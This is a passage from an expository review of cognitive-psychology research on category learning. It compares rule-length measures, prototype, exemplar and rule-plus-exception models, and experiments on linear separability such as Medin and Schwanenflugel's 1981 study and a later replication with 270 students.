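If rules can use "or else", the predicted order from easiest to hardest is I, II, V and VI tied, III, and IV. Type VI, which most experiments find the hardest, would then be easier than Type IV, a family resemblance. We could equally well add the operation "at least two of", which would shorten the rule for Type IV to three literals and change the order again.

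All of these sets of operations can express the same categories and differ only in the length of the formulas they produce. For categories this small, adding a single operation can remove seven literals out of ten, even though Feldman calls Boolean complexity an "essentially universal" measure. Someone who chose the operations after seeing the data could therefore justify several orders of difficulty, so the choice has to rest on independent evidence about which operations people find easy.

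### Three scores that avoid the shortest formula

Several psychologists have proposed measures that don't require anyone to find a shortest formula. One came from Feldman himself, who replaced Boolean complexity with *algebraic complexity*. Aitkin and Feldman (2006), in *Subjective Complexity of Categories Defined over Three-Valued Features*, explain how it works. The method describes a category by the regularities that all its members obey, each in the form of an "if … then" statement. The number of conditions before the "then" is the *degree* of the regularity, written *K*. The white cards need one regularity of degree 0, which is just "white". Type III needs two of degree 1, "if black then triangle" and "if triangle then large". Type VI needs four of degree 2, such as "if white and square then large". The complexity is a weighted count,

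*C* = Σ *w*ₖ λₖ

where λₖ is the number of regularities of degree *K* in the smallest sufficient set and the weights *w*ₖ grow with the degree. In the version that Vigo describes, the weights for three dimensions come to −½, 0 and ½. Types II, III and IV all then score exactly 0, so this measure does not separate Type II from its neighbours either. It explains about half the variance across all 76 of Feldman's concepts.

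Its main advantage is that it also works for features with more than two values. Aitkin and Feldman tested this on 14 students, using nine figures in three colours and three shapes. Each student studied 54 categories and was less accurate on the complex ones. The trend was statistically reliable but small, explaining 6% of the variance for categories that split the figures three against six and 11% for those that split them four against five. These percentages are based on individual students' scores, which are much noisier than the averages in the amoeba study, so we can't compare them directly with the 50% above. The results still give modest support to the claim that algebraic complexity gives "a good account" of how easily people learn such categories.

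Vigo starts from what happens to a category when its members change. Take all the members and switch one feature of each, so that white cards become black and black cards become white. Then count the proportion of the changed cards that belong to the original category, and repeat this for every dimension. For the white cards, switching the colour leaves no card in the category, while switching the shape or the size leaves them all in, which gives proportions of 0, 1 and 1. Vigo combines the proportions into a degree of invariance, Φ, and then into a complexity, Ψ:

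Φ = √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃²)  and  Ψ = *n* / (Φ + 1)

where *n* is the number of members. In Type II, switching the size leaves every card in, and switching colour or shape leaves none, so Φ is 1 and Ψ is 4/2 = 2. In Types III and IV each of the three switches leaves half the cards in. That gives a Φ of 0.87 and a Ψ of 2.14.

On the cube from the previous section, Types III and IV have three edges between members and Type II has only two. Type II still has the higher invariance because both its edges run in the size direction, and squaring the proportions gives extra weight to a dimension that never affects membership. The simple similarity sum ignores the direction of the edges, which is why it placed Type II near the bottom.

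The formula also predicts that "and" is easier than "or" (1 against 1.54) without a separate parity factor. It explained 64% of the variance on the 41 types, much more than rule length did, but 42% on all 76 concepts, which is less than complexity and parity explain together. Vigo stresses that the measure has no adjustable parameters, but the form of the formula is still a choice. An alternative version that uses an exponential function of Φ explained 58% on the 41 types.

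Goodwin and Johnson-Laird favour their own theory of *mental models*, which holds that people think by representing possibilities. A learner starts with one model for each member of the category and then drops any feature that makes no difference. In Type III, the large and small white squares merge into "white square", and the white and black large triangles merge into "large triangle", which leaves two models. Type IV needs three ("white square", "large white", "large square"). The predicted difficulty is the number of models left, which is the number of alternatives in the rule, regardless of how many features each one mentions.

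The number of models explained 57% of the variance across the 76 concepts. When Goodwin and Johnson-Laird combined it with algebraic complexity in one regression, each measure explained some variance that the other missed. They acknowledge that current theories leave about half of the variance unexplained.

### A learner that weighs rules against errors

The measures so far give each category a fixed score. A model of the learner can also predict which mistakes people make as they learn. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, by Goodman, Tenenbaum, Feldman and colleagues, presents one such model, called Rational Rules.

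The model begins with a small grammar that generates rules. Each rule consists of one or more alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative is a list of feature values joined by "and". Building a rule takes a series of choices, such as whether to add another feature, which one, and with which value. Every choice has a probability below one, so long rules start out less probable than short ones. These probabilities are unknown, so the model averages over all their possible values, which gives a slight advantage to rules that use the same feature twice.

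The learner then sees labelled examples and updates its beliefs:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(rule) × *e*^(−*bQ*)

*Q* is the number of examples that the rule gets wrong. The parameter *b* sets how much each error lowers the rule's probability, on the assumption that a few examples may be flukes that the learner should ignore. When *b* is 3, each error makes a rule about 20 times less probable.

At that setting the model's error rates for Types I to VI are 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48%, which matches the 1961 order. Type II has a lower error rate than Type III even though both have a four-literal rule. A rough calculation shows why. A one-feature rule starts out more than ten thousand times as probable as a four-literal rule. In Types III, IV and V, the best one-feature rule gets two cards wrong, which reduces its probability by a factor of about 400. It is still more probable than the exact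 rule, so the model mostly uses it and is wrong about a quarter of the time. In Type II a one-feature rule gets four cards wrong, which reduces its probability by a factor of about 160,000 and makes it less probable than the exact rule.

When *b* is 1, four errors make a rule only about 55 times less probable. The one-feature rule then remains plausible in Type II as well, even though it is right only half the time there, and Type II becomes harder than Types III, IV and V. Goodman and colleagues point out that monkeys, and people learning colours, show the same reversal, but they leave open whether the prediction is "illuminating or accidental". Repeating the examples has the same effect in the model as raising *b*, so under the model Type II should start out harder than Types III to V and become easier than them with practice.

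Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, could replicate the published results only after adding grammar rules that require every definition to mention at least one feature. They suspect that the original program included these rules but the published diagram left them out. They then gave a neural network the same bias by training it on 10,000 concepts drawn from the grammar. The network showed the same general order on the six types and the reversal at low values of *b*.

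The table puts the scores side by side. A higher score means a harder category, and only the scores within a row are comparable.

| Measure | I | II | III | IV | V | VI | Variance explained, all 76 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman's published lengths | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 | about 50% (with parity) |
| Corrected lengths | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | – |
| Algebraic complexity | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | about 50% |
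| Invariance-based complexity | 1.66 | 2 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.34 | 4 | 42% |
| Number of mental models | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| Rational Rules, error rate at *b* = 3 | 0% | 17% | 24% | 24% | 25% | 48% | – |

Type I is the easiest and Type VI the hardest under every measure. Only the invariance measure and Rational Rules correctly make Type II easier than both III and IV; the published lengths do too, but those lengths are wrong. The percentages in the last column are all based on the same 76 accuracy scores, which Feldman collected with a single procedure, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence for preferring one theory to another.

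### The rules people give

We can also ask people what rule they are using. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird describe an experiment in which people learned which positions of three switches turned on a light. Only 2% of the participants' descriptions were minimal Boolean ones. Most were lists of alternatives, as the mental-models theory predicts, and many used words that can't appear in a Boolean formula. One person wrote that the light comes on when "switches one and two are in the same position", which is a Type II rule. Others counted the switches that pointed to the right.

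People found one of these concepts easy, although every theory predicted it would be hard. The light came on when all three switches were on or all three were off. Written as a Boolean formula, this rule needs six literals, as many as listing the two cases in full. But "all on or all off" is a short description for anyone who can use the word "all".

Experiments can also help settle which operations to allow. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2010), in *Beyond Boolean logic*, found that people can learn concepts that simple Boolean logic cannot express, and compared several richer logical languages by how well each predicts people's answers. A language chosen this way still needs testing on new categories.

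Rule length depends on the choice of features as much as on the choice of operations. Goodman and colleagues point out that with two continuous features, there is no reason in advance to prefer the features themselves to their sum and difference, but the choice changes the model's predictions. The same is true of the cards. Suppose we describe each card by its colour, its size and whether it "matches", where white squares and black triangles match and the other cards don't. These three features still distinguish all eight cards. But Type II now takes only one literal ("matching"), and "square", which used to take one, takes four ("white and matching, or black and not matching"). The invariance score and the number of mental models change in the same way.

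This hardly matters for coloured shapes, because nobody sees "matching" before they see squares and triangles. It matters more for a category taken from a neural network, whose members may be sentences or medical images with no agreed list of features. Before calculating the length of its rule, a researcher has to find out which properties people notice in those inputs and which ways of combining the properties people find natural.

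## Prototype, exemplar and rule models fitted to learning data

Rule length is a property of the category, not the learner. Psychologists also study what learners remember after seeing some examples. This might be an average of the examples, the examples themselves or a rule. They can't observe these memories directly, so they test assumptions about them by fitting models to people's answers.

Each model is a formula for the probability that a person will put a particular item in category A. It contains a few unknown numbers, called parameters, such as the share of attention the learner gives to colour. Researchers find the parameter values that bring the predictions closest to the percentages observed in an experiment, then do the same for a rival model with a different assumption about memory. If one model fits much better, that is evidence for its assumption. The best evidence comes from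 items for which the models make different predictions whatever their parameter values.

### Typical birds and unseen dot patterns

In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch found that people consider some members of an everyday category better examples than others. They reliably rate a robin and an eagle differently as examples of birds, and a chair and a hammock differently as examples of furniture. She and Carolyn Mervis asked people to list the properties of each member, and could predict the ratings fairly well from the number of properties a member shared with the others. According to Goldstone and colleagues, people also confirm more quickly that a typical member belongs to the category, name it earlier when listing members, and more readily assume that what is true of it is true of the rest.

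A definition treats every member alike, so these findings fit a prototype better than a rule. Rosch was more cautious, and meant her principles to describe how categories form in a culture, not to serve as "a model of how categories are processed" in the mind.

In Posner and Keele's dot-pattern experiments, introduced earlier, people did well on prototypes they had never seen, and they classified a distorted pattern more accurately the closer it was to its prototype. *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978) reviews later experiments, which found that people classify an unseen prototype almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they trained on, and that over several days they forget the trained patterns more than the prototype. The obvious explanation is that learners store an average and gradually forget the individual patterns.

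### One card under three models

Medin and Schaffer proposed that stored cases alone could produce both results. To test this, they designed a set of nine training items, five in category A and four in category B, now called the 5-4 structure. Suppose each of our cards now shows either one figure or two. We can write a card as four digits, for colour, shape, size and number, where 1 means white, square, large or single, and 0 means black, triangular, small or double.

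| Category A | Category B |
|---|---|
| A1: 1110 | B1: 1100 |
| A2: 1010 | B2: 0110 |
| A3: 1011 | B3: 0001 |
| A4: 1101 | B4: 0000 |
| A5: 0111 | |

No single feature settles membership. The usual prototypes are 1111 for A and 0000 for B, although B is evenly split on shape.

The prototype and exemplar models can use the same measure of similarity. For each dimension *k* on which two cards differ, their similarity shrinks by a factor *sₖ* between 0 and 1, and the factors multiply:

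sim(*x*, *y*) = product of *sₖ* over the dimensions on which *x* and *y* differ, with *sₖ* = *e*^(−*c wₖ*)

Here *wₖ* is the share of attention that goes to dimension *k*, and *c* is how easily the learner tells the items apart overall. A dimension that gets no attention has a factor of 1, so differences on it don't count. Medin and Schaffer multiply the factors so that a single difference can outweigh many similarities. For example, people don't classify a mannequin as a person, even though it resembles one in most respects.

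In the **prototype model**, the learner compares a card with the two prototypes:

P(A) = sim(*x*, prototype A) / [sim(*x*, prototype A) + sim(*x*, prototype B)]

In the **exemplar model**, the learner compares it with every stored card and adds up the similarities:

P(A) = Σ sim(*x*, cards in A) / [Σ sim(*x*, cards in A) + Σ sim(*x*, cards in B)]

A2, the pair of large white triangles, differs from each prototype in two features. With every factor at 0.3, its similarity to each prototype is 0.09, so the prototype model gives it a 50% chance of being classified as A. In the exemplar model, A2 has a similarity of 1 to its own stored copy, 0.3 each to A1 and A3, and 0.027 each to A4 and A5, which adds up to 1.654. Its similarities to the B cards add up to 0.297. The exemplar model therefore gives it a 1.654 / 1.951, or 85%, chance of being classified as A.

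The **rule-plus-exception model**, RULEX, comes from Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*. It describes a learner who forms simple rules and remembers occasional exceptions. Navarro (2005), in *Analyzing the RULEX Model of Category Learning*, sets out the steps. The learner begins by trying rules about one feature and drops each at its first mistake. If they all fail, the learner looks for a one-feature or two-feature rule that works fairly well. Such a rule gets a minimum number of trials, after which the learner abandons it if its accuracy falls below a lax standard, and adopts it for good if it passes a stricter one at the end of the trial period. From then on, whenever the rule fails, the learner may memorise the card as an exception, with probability

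σγ^*m*

where σ is the chance of storing a first exception, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and *m* is the number of exceptions already stored. There is also a small chance of a slip on any answer.

The rules "white cards are A" and "large cards are A" each classify seven of the nine cards correctly, and no two-feature rule does better. A2 is both white and large, so a learner who has settled on either rule will call it an A unless they misapply the rule.

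The table repeats the calculation for A1, the pair of large white squares. The observed percentages are Medin and Schaffer's results with geometric figures, as given in *Cobweb* (Lian, Varma and MacLellan, 2024).

| Probability of answering "A" | Prototype model | Exemplar model | RULEX, "white" or "large" rule | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (1110) | 92% | 71% | nearly 100% | 78% |
| A2 (1010) | 50% | 85% | nearly 100% | 88% |

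Changing the attention weights changes the prototype model's percentages but can never make A2 easier than A1, because the two cards differ only in shape and A1 has the shape that is more typical of category A. If the learner ignores shape, the model predicts that the cards are equally easy. The exemplar model predicts that A2 is easier because A2 is one feature away from two other A cards and at least two away from every B card, while A1 is one feature away from both B1 and B2.

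RULEX predicts percentages between 0 and 100 when it averages over learners with different rules and exceptions. Navarro's version stores exceptions as whole cards, but in the original model, one exception can cover several cards. Someone who remembered B1 only as "white, square, double" would misplace A1 but not A2, which may help the model reproduce the order people show.

### How stored cases imitate a prototype

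With the same factors of 0.3, the exemplar model gives the card 1111, the prototype of category A, an 86% chance of being called an A. That is slightly higher than the figure for A2, even though A2 was a training card and 1111 was not. The chance is high because four of the five A cards differ from 1111 in only one feature. The exemplar model therefore predicts the prototype advantage without storing a prototype.

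The model can also explain why forgetting lowers accuracy more on trained items than on new ones. Medin and Schaffer assume that memories become less distinct over time, so the similarity factors move towards 1. In an example with six training items, they raise every factor from 0.1 to 0.4. Accuracy falls from 91% to 69% on a new item and from 91% to 63% on a trained item by their figures, though their formula gives 66% for the trained item. Accuracy falls more on the trained item because it had relied on a near-perfect match with its own stored copy, and that match now counts for less relative to the other stored items.

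### Learning where to attend

The exemplar formula also shows why attention matters for the six types. With every factor set to 0.3, it gives average accuracies of 77% for Type I, 72% for Type IV, 71% for Type III, 66% for Type V, 64% for Type II and 58% for Type VI. Like the simple similarity sum, it wrongly makes Type II harder than Types III to V, because differences in size still affect the result even though size is irrelevant to Type II.

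If the learner ignores size and divides the same total attention between colour and shape, accuracy on Type II rises to 76%. Accuracy on Types III, IV and V stays at about 72% or below however that attention is divided, because all three dimensions are relevant to them.

Medin and Schaffer did not specify how people learn where to attend. John Kruschke's ALCOVE (1992) fills that gap with a network that has one unit for each stored example. Each example votes for the categories with a strength that depends on its similarity to the current item. After feedback, the network compares the total vote *vₖ* for each category with the correct value *tₖ*, which is 1 for the right category and 0 for the other. It then makes two adjustments:

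change in the link from example *m* to category *k* = λ (*tₖ* − *vₖ*) sim(*x*, *m*)

change in attention to dimension *i* = −λ′ Σₘ [Σₖ (*tₖ* − *vₖ*) *aₘₖ*] sim(*x*, *m*) *c* |*xᵢ* − *mᵢ*|

The first sum runs over the stored examples, *aₘₖ* is the current strength of a link, and λ and λ′ are learning rates. The bracket is positive when a stronger vote from example *m* would have reduced the error. In that case, attention decreases on any dimension where the current item differs from *m*, which makes the two more similar. If *m* pushed the answer the wrong way, attention to those dimensions increases. In Type II, a small white square would help the learner classify a large white square, so attention to size falls.

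Nosofsky and colleagues fitted ALCOVE and three other models to the learning curves from their 1994 experiment, and ALCOVE fitted best overall. The experiment with colours was a stricter test, because exemplar models had predicted that Type II would lose its advantage there, and it did. When Nosofsky and Palmeri fitted ALCOVE to those results, the best-fitting attention learning rate was exactly zero. With four parameters, the model explained 94.2% of the variance in 150 error rates and put all six types in the correct order of difficulty.

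### The dispute over nine cards

Many experiments with the 5-4 structure favoured the exemplar model. In *Thirty Categorization Results in Search of a Model* (2000), J. David Smith and John Paul Minda, two of the psychologists behind the monkey study, collected 30 sets of results and warned that findings from this structure may generalise only narrowly. They considered its categories too small and too poorly differentiated to be typical. In the table of cards, two cards from the same category differ in 2.06 features on average, and two from different categories differ in 2.35. When categories overlap this much, averaging the cards in each category helps little, and memorising all nine is a sensible strategy.

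Smith and Minda also argued that the exemplar model fits better only because it reproduces people's advantage on the training items. Each of the nine training cards has a perfect match in the exemplar model's memory, but only card B4 matches a stored prototype. Other models fitted equally well once Smith and Minda added a memory for the training items, and this memory could work more simply than the exemplar model assumes. They added that an important qualitative prediction of exemplar theory did not hold across the 30 sets.

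Robert Nosofsky, a leading exemplar theorist, replied that some of the data sets were not fair tests. According to the summary of his reply in *Yet Another Look at Thirty Categorization Results*, by Vanpaemel, Pattyn and Storms, six of them came from people who had first been trained on the features typical of each category, so the task no longer had the 5-4 structure. Nosofsky also found that people told to use a prototype or a rule showed the same pattern on A1 and A2 as people given the standard task.

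Vanpaemel and colleagues then fitted many more models to the same data. Because a learner might average some cards and keep others separate, the models covered every way of grouping the cards in a category and replacing each group with its average. The five A cards can be grouped in 52 ways and the four B cards in 15, which makes 780 models. These include the prototype model, which puts all the cards in a category into one group, and the exemplar model, which puts each card in its own group.

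The exemplar model had the best average rank over all 30 sets, 82.6 against 251.7 for the prototype model. Without ten doubtful sets, the average ranks were 29.4 and 344.8. But the exemplar model fit best in only two sets and the prototype model in none, and 25 different models fit best in at least one. Exemplar storage is therefore a good general summary of these experiments, though models that average some of the examples together fit many individual results better.

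The objection about small categories is harder to answer with the same nine cards, but exemplar theorists have since tested the model on natural categories. Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel taught novices to sort pictures of rocks into the classes geologists use, in *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*.

### Mixed accounts and changes of strategy

Other models let the amount of detail in memory depend on the category. SUSTAIN, which Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis published in 2004, stores clusters of similar items. It starts with one cluster and adds another when the existing ones lead to a wrong answer. It usually ends up with two clusters for Type I, four for Type II and eight for Type VI, one for every card. Categories that need more clusters are harder to learn. When a category has a single cluster, that cluster works like a prototype, and when every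 item has its own cluster, the clusters work like a set of exemplars.

Kenneth Kurtz's divergent autoencoder, DIVA (2007), is a small neural network that learns to reproduce each item's features after passing them through a shared hidden layer. Each category has its own set of output units, and only those for the correct category are trained on a given item. To classify a new item, the network tries to reproduce it on both sets of outputs and favours the category with less error. In effect, it learns which combinations of features to expect in each category, without storing clusters or individual items.

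People may also change strategy as they learn. The bug learners described earlier did worse than chance on the exceptions at first, as if they had started with a one-feature rule. In 2002 Mark Johansen and Thomas Palmeri tracked how individuals classified new items during training. Early on, people relied on single features, and later they behaved as if comparing each item with remembered cases. Johansen and Palmeri warned that a change in the information people use need not mean a switch from one memory system to another.

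In 1998, Smith and Minda reported a different shift, in which the prototype model had a strong advantage early in learning that gradually faded. This happened with larger, better differentiated categories. With small, poorly differentiated ones, the exemplar model did better from the beginning. Vanpaemel and colleagues also found an early exemplar advantage for small categories. In two data sets collected early in learning, the exemplar model ranked fifth of the 780 models and the prototype model 640th. But in three data sets where people had to answer by a deadline, the prototype model ranked second and the exemplar model 81st.

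### When different models fit equally well

RULEX and ALCOVE make opposite assumptions about memory, but both predicted the average answers to new items extremely well in *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning*. Each had trouble with some of the patterns shown by individual people. The card 1000, a pair of small white triangles, shows how averages can hide the difference between following a rule and comparing with remembered examples. Someone who follows "white cards are A" always calls it an A, while someone who follows "large cards are A" always calls it a B. A group split evenly between these rules would call it an A 50% of the time on average, and the exemplar model with factors of 0.3 gives 45% for every learner. It would take a lot of data to distinguish those averages, but a few answers from each person could reveal who was following a rule.

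Even the contrast between A1 and A2 doesn't show whether a learner stores prototypes or exemplars. Cobweb, the program that Lian and colleagues tested, sorts examples into a tree of increasingly specific groups. When it predicted categories from the most specific level, it slightly favoured A2 (75.0% against 73.5%), as an exemplar model would. When it used a more general level, it slightly favoured A1 (83.7% against 82.6%), as a prototype model would. The gaps are tiny, but both come from the same tree. Goldstone and colleagues note more generally that such evidence supports a representation only when combined with a particular process for using it.

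*Exemplar-based accounts of multiple-system phenomena in perceptual categorization* (Nosofsky and Johansen, 2000) shows that exemplar models can also account for results that seem to need stored prototypes or rules. A good fit shows that a model is sufficient to explain the data, but it rules out a rival only if the rival can't produce the same data with any parameter values. The simple prototype model is ruled out in this way when people do better on A2 than on A1. Researchers can also test it with categories that no weighted sum of the features separates, because it chooses using such a sum and so can't learn these categories without errors. Correct predictions made before the data exist are even stronger evidence, as in the experiment with colours.

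Which of the well-fitting models is right may not matter much for ranking categories by difficulty. A more important problem is that the models' parameters are usually estimated from the answers the models are supposed to explain. Nosofsky and Palmeri partly avoided this by asking 34 other students to rate how similar pairs of colours looked, and building ALCOVE's similarities from the ratings. Someone studying a network's concept could collect the same kind of ratings for the network's inputs before teaching the concept to anyone, but would still have to estimate how well people can shift their attention.

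## Experiments on linear separability

To test the simple prototype model, experimenters have taught people categories that are not *linearly separable*. Two categories are linearly separable if a weighted sum of the features and a cut-off can divide them without a mistake. On the cube of eight cards, this means that a flat sheet can separate one category's corners from the other's. The white cards form a face, so a sheet parallel to that face cuts them off (Type I). A tilted sheet cuts off the large white square and its three neighbours, which make up the family resemblance category (Type IV). No flat sheet can divide the categories in the other four types.

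A learner who compares each card with two prototypes is in effect using such a sheet. Each feature on which the prototypes differ counts toward one category or the other, by an amount that depends only on the attention it gets. White, for example, counts the same on a large card as on a small one. The learner adds up the evidence and picks the category with more. The sheet lies midway between the prototypes. If a member of category A lies on B's side of the sheet, the prototype model will call it a B more often than an A, however long the training lasts. The exemplar model has no such limit, because it responds to combinations of features.

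### Two structures with the same average similarity

A fair test of linear separability compares a separable structure with a non-separable one whose members are equally alike on average. Type VI, for example, is non-separable, but people could find it hard just because no two of its members are neighbours on the cube. The pair below, which uses six of our eight cards, is matched for average similarity. The digits stand for colour, shape and size, with 1 for white, square or large.

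| Structure | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | Small white square (110), large white triangle (101), large black square (011) | Large black triangle (001), small black square (010), small white triangle (100) |
| Non-separable | Small white square (110), small white triangle (100), large black triangle (001) | Large black square (011), small black square (010), large white triangle (101) |

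In the separable structure, every A card has two of the values white, square and large, and every B card has one, so counting these values is enough to classify a card.

No weighted sum can separate the categories in the other structure. Category A includes the small white square and the large black triangle, and category B includes the small black square and the large white triangle. Each pair has one white card and one black, one square and one triangle, and one large card and one small, so the two pairs have the same total score whatever the weights are. But if both A cards scored above the cut-off and both B cards below it, the A pair would have the higher total.

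In both structures, two cards from the same category differ in 2 features on average, and two cards from opposite categories differ in 1.67. A card is thus slightly more like its opponents than its fellow members, which makes these very loose categories. (The usual index of coherence, the structure ratio, comes to 1.25 for both, and it rises above 1 only because it counts each card as matching itself. A ratio of 2 would indicate a strong family resemblance.)

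Although the averages don't show it, the non-separable structure has two pairs of neighbours inside its categories and four that cross the boundary between them, while the separable structure has none inside and six across. The exemplar model gives close neighbours extra weight, so it does better on the non-separable structure. The table shows how often each model gives the right answer when every mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.3, as in the previous section.

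| Cards | Exemplar model | Prototype model |
|---|---|---|
| Separable structure: all six cards | 65% | 77% |
| Non-separable: small white triangle, large black square | 77% | 97% |
| Non-separable: small white square, small black square | 73% | 77% |
| Non-separable: large black triangle, large white triangle | 62% | 23% |
| Non-separable structure: average | 71% | 66% |

The prototypes of the non-separable structure are the small white triangle and the large black square. Two exceptions resemble the other category's prototype more closely than their own. They are the large black triangle, which belongs with the small white triangle, and the large white triangle, which belongs with the large black square. The prototype model misclassifies both most of the time.

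The exemplar model's preference doesn't depend on choosing 0.3. If every mismatch multiplies similarity by *s*, the model's average accuracy is higher for the non-separable structure by

2*s*(1 − *s*)² / 3(1 + 2*s* + 2*s*² + *s*³)

which is positive for every *s* between 0 and 1. The two models therefore disagree about which structure is easier, and the answer has to come from people.

### The 1981 experiment

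*Linear separability in classification learning* (Medin and Schwanenflugel, 1981) reports four experiments on this question. In the fourth, 16 people learned each of the two structures above. The items were photographs of faces that differed in hair colour, hair length and type of smile, and nobody saw the same photograph twice. Training ran for up to 18 blocks of six faces and ended early for anyone who completed two blocks in a row without a mistake.

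People who learned the separable structure made 39.5 errors on average, and those who learned the nonseparable one made 38. Medin and Schwanenflugel concluded that they had no evidence that linear separability was "a major constraint on human classification performance". The result became a standard argument for exemplar models and against prototype models, and later against neural networks that learn separable categories too easily.

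The experiment was weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. Only 11 of the 32 people ever reached two perfect blocks. The average was 38 errors in 108 trials, or 35%, and someone who sorted the faces by hair colour alone would have got a third of them wrong in either structure. Most of the learners may have done little more than that. If so, the experiment compared two groups who had not learned the categories, and a tie between them cannot show which category is easier to master.

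### The replication with 270 people

Levering, Conaway and Kurtz, in *Linear separability and human category learning*, repeated the experiment with black and white squares and triangles in two sizes. Their full study, published in 2020, had 270 students; 144 were taught the separable structure and 126 the non-separable one. Everyone had to complete all 25 blocks, and then classified the cards again without feedback.

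The non-separable structure was easier to learn. Accuracy during training averaged 80.6% for the group given that structure and 74.5% for the group given the separable one, and the gap stayed about the same throughout. On the final test, the groups scored 92.3% and 83.8%, respectively. An effect of this size would have reached significance in the 1981 experiment only about a quarter of the time, which explains why that experiment found no significant difference.

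During training, learners averaged 75.5% correct on the exceptions and 83.2% on the other four cards, but by the final test the difference was no longer reliable. Only 18 of the 126 people got an exception wrong even once, and only three put both exceptions in the wrong category, as a strict prototype learner would.

Averages conceal different kinds of learner here. Levering and her colleagues scored each person by how much worse they did on the exceptions than on the rest, then divided them into three groups:

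- 32 people struggled badly with the exceptions.
- 56 people found them somewhat harder than the other cards.
- 38 people found them easier, or no different.

The scores formed a single smooth peak, so the cut-offs between the groups are arbitrary. But the last group is hard for every theory to explain, because theories based on prototypes, stored examples and rules with exceptions all predict that these cards should be the hardest. After training, people in this group also rated all the cards as equally typical. The researchers suspect that these people memorised six separate labels and happened to start with the exceptions. Among the other 88 people, 56 made errors that fitted a one-feature rule with memorised exceptions, though they favoured one dimension more than expected by chance.

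People who learned the separable structure did not behave like prototype learners either. The experimenters had held back its two prototypes, the large white square and the small black triangle, from training. People assigned these cards to the nearer category 53.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing, although anyone who had formed an average should have placed them confidently. The result was the same for the 67 people who made no errors on the trained cards. Most people put the two new cards in different categories, but 55 had them the right way round and 45 the wrong way. The exemplar model at 0.3 predicts 77% correct, so this finding counts against it too.

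In an earlier sample from the same project, 69 learners of the separable structure were asked directly how typical the prototypes were compared with the cards they had trained on. Twenty usually judged the prototypes more typical, and 36 usually judged them less typical. How well they had learned made no difference to these judgments.

Levering and colleagues then simulated the experiment with ALCOVE, SUSTAIN and DIVA, the learning models described in the previous section. All three reproduced the advantage of the non-separable structure. A version of ALCOVE that stored prototypes instead of examples did not, though it had the same ability to learn where to attend.

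### Is it really rule length?

Rosedahl and Ashby (2022) explain this result differently in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty*. They point out that the non-separable category has the shorter logical formula, with a Boolean complexity of 5, compared with 8 for the separable one. On that view, people learned it faster because its rule is simpler, and linear separability is irrelevant.

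The gap between 5 and 8 arises partly because the formulas count the two cards that learners never saw in training as non-members. If each formula can instead include or exclude those cards, whichever makes it shorter, the non-separable category becomes "small white cards and black triangles", with four literals, and the separable one becomes "at least two of white, square and large", with five. The rule-length account still predicts the right order, but by only one literal.

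Rosedahl and Ashby also cite the six types. In the 1994 replication, Types III, IV and V had error rates of 6.1%, 6.5% and 7.5%, so the only separable one, Type IV, was in the middle. Rosedahl and Ashby's argument assumes that all three types have the same rule length, but the lengths differ in the corrected formulas. Even so, the error rates give no evidence that being separable makes Type IV easier to learn.

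### Larger categories

Smith and Minda objected to the nine-card structure because small, poorly differentiated categories encourage people to memorise, and the same objection applies to categories of three cards. In *Straight talk about linear separability* (1997), Smith, Murray and Minda repeated the earlier experiments with larger, better differentiated categories. They concluded from the pattern of errors and from fitted models that prototypes and a linear separability constraint may have a stronger influence on such categories.

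Rosedahl and Ashby interpret the same experiments differently. They agree that both structures were equally difficult overall, but add that people did badly on the exceptions, which suggests that they were using a linear strategy. The two interpretations are compatible, because if most items are easy because they lie close to their prototype, a learner can get every exception wrong and still have a respectable average.

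In 2001, Blair and Homa found a clearer learning advantage for separable categories. They gave people four categories to learn instead of two, with either three or nine patterns in each, and kept the overall category structure equivalent. More individuals behaved as if they were limited to linear boundaries when the categories had nine members than when they had three, and an exemplar model could not account for much of the data. This is the strongest evidence that the 1981 conclusion doesn't extend to larger categories. Rosedahl and Ashby object that with four categories it is less clear what linear separability means. In a third study from 2001, Maddox and Filoteo also found that separable categories were easier, but Rosedahl and Ashby object that the best possible score differed between the two structures.

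A more recent result has a similar flaw. In *Multitask learning over shared subspaces*, people averaged 73.5% on tasks with a linear solution and 58.9% on tasks without one. The highest achievable scores were nearly equal, at 93% and 95%, but everyone did the linear tasks last, so practice could explain the whole difference.

Rosedahl and Ashby tried to remove such confounds. Their items were striped discs that varied continuously in stripe width and tilt. If we plot width against tilt, each category fills a long band, and the learner has to find the gap between two bands. The gap was a straight diagonal for one group of 40 students and a curve for a second group, so in the second case no straight line could separate the categories. Both gaps had the same width, both structures allowed perfect accuracy, and the ratio of similarity within categories to similarity between them was almost the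 same. A third group learned the straight version with the bands stretched from 50 units to 80, which changes neither the boundary nor the best strategy.

Over the last 100 of 600 trials, accuracy was almost identical with the curved gap and the short straight one, and the data favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about six to one. Stretching the bands raised the error rate from 23% to 32%. Rosedahl and Ashby also ran the analysis on just the 75 learners who did not seem to guess or use a simple verbal rule, since the others might have blurred the comparison. These learners scored 85% with the short straight bands, 82% with the curved ones and 77% with the long straight ones. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the two were equally hard.

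This experiment goes further than the six-card experiment because it uses hundreds of different items, too many to memorise. It also shows that a separable category can be harder to learn than a non-separable one merely because its members are more spread out. It doesn't show whether Blair and Homa's result comes from the number of categories, the kind of patterns they used or separability itself.

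### When people add up features

All of these experiments used shapes, faces or patterns about which learners had no particular expectations. William Wattenmaker and his colleagues showed in 1986 that expectations can determine whether separable or nonseparable categories are easier to learn. They varied the context and instructions to bring different background knowledge to mind. Separable categories were easier when that knowledge encouraged people to add up separate features, and nonseparable categories were easier when it drew attention to relations between features.

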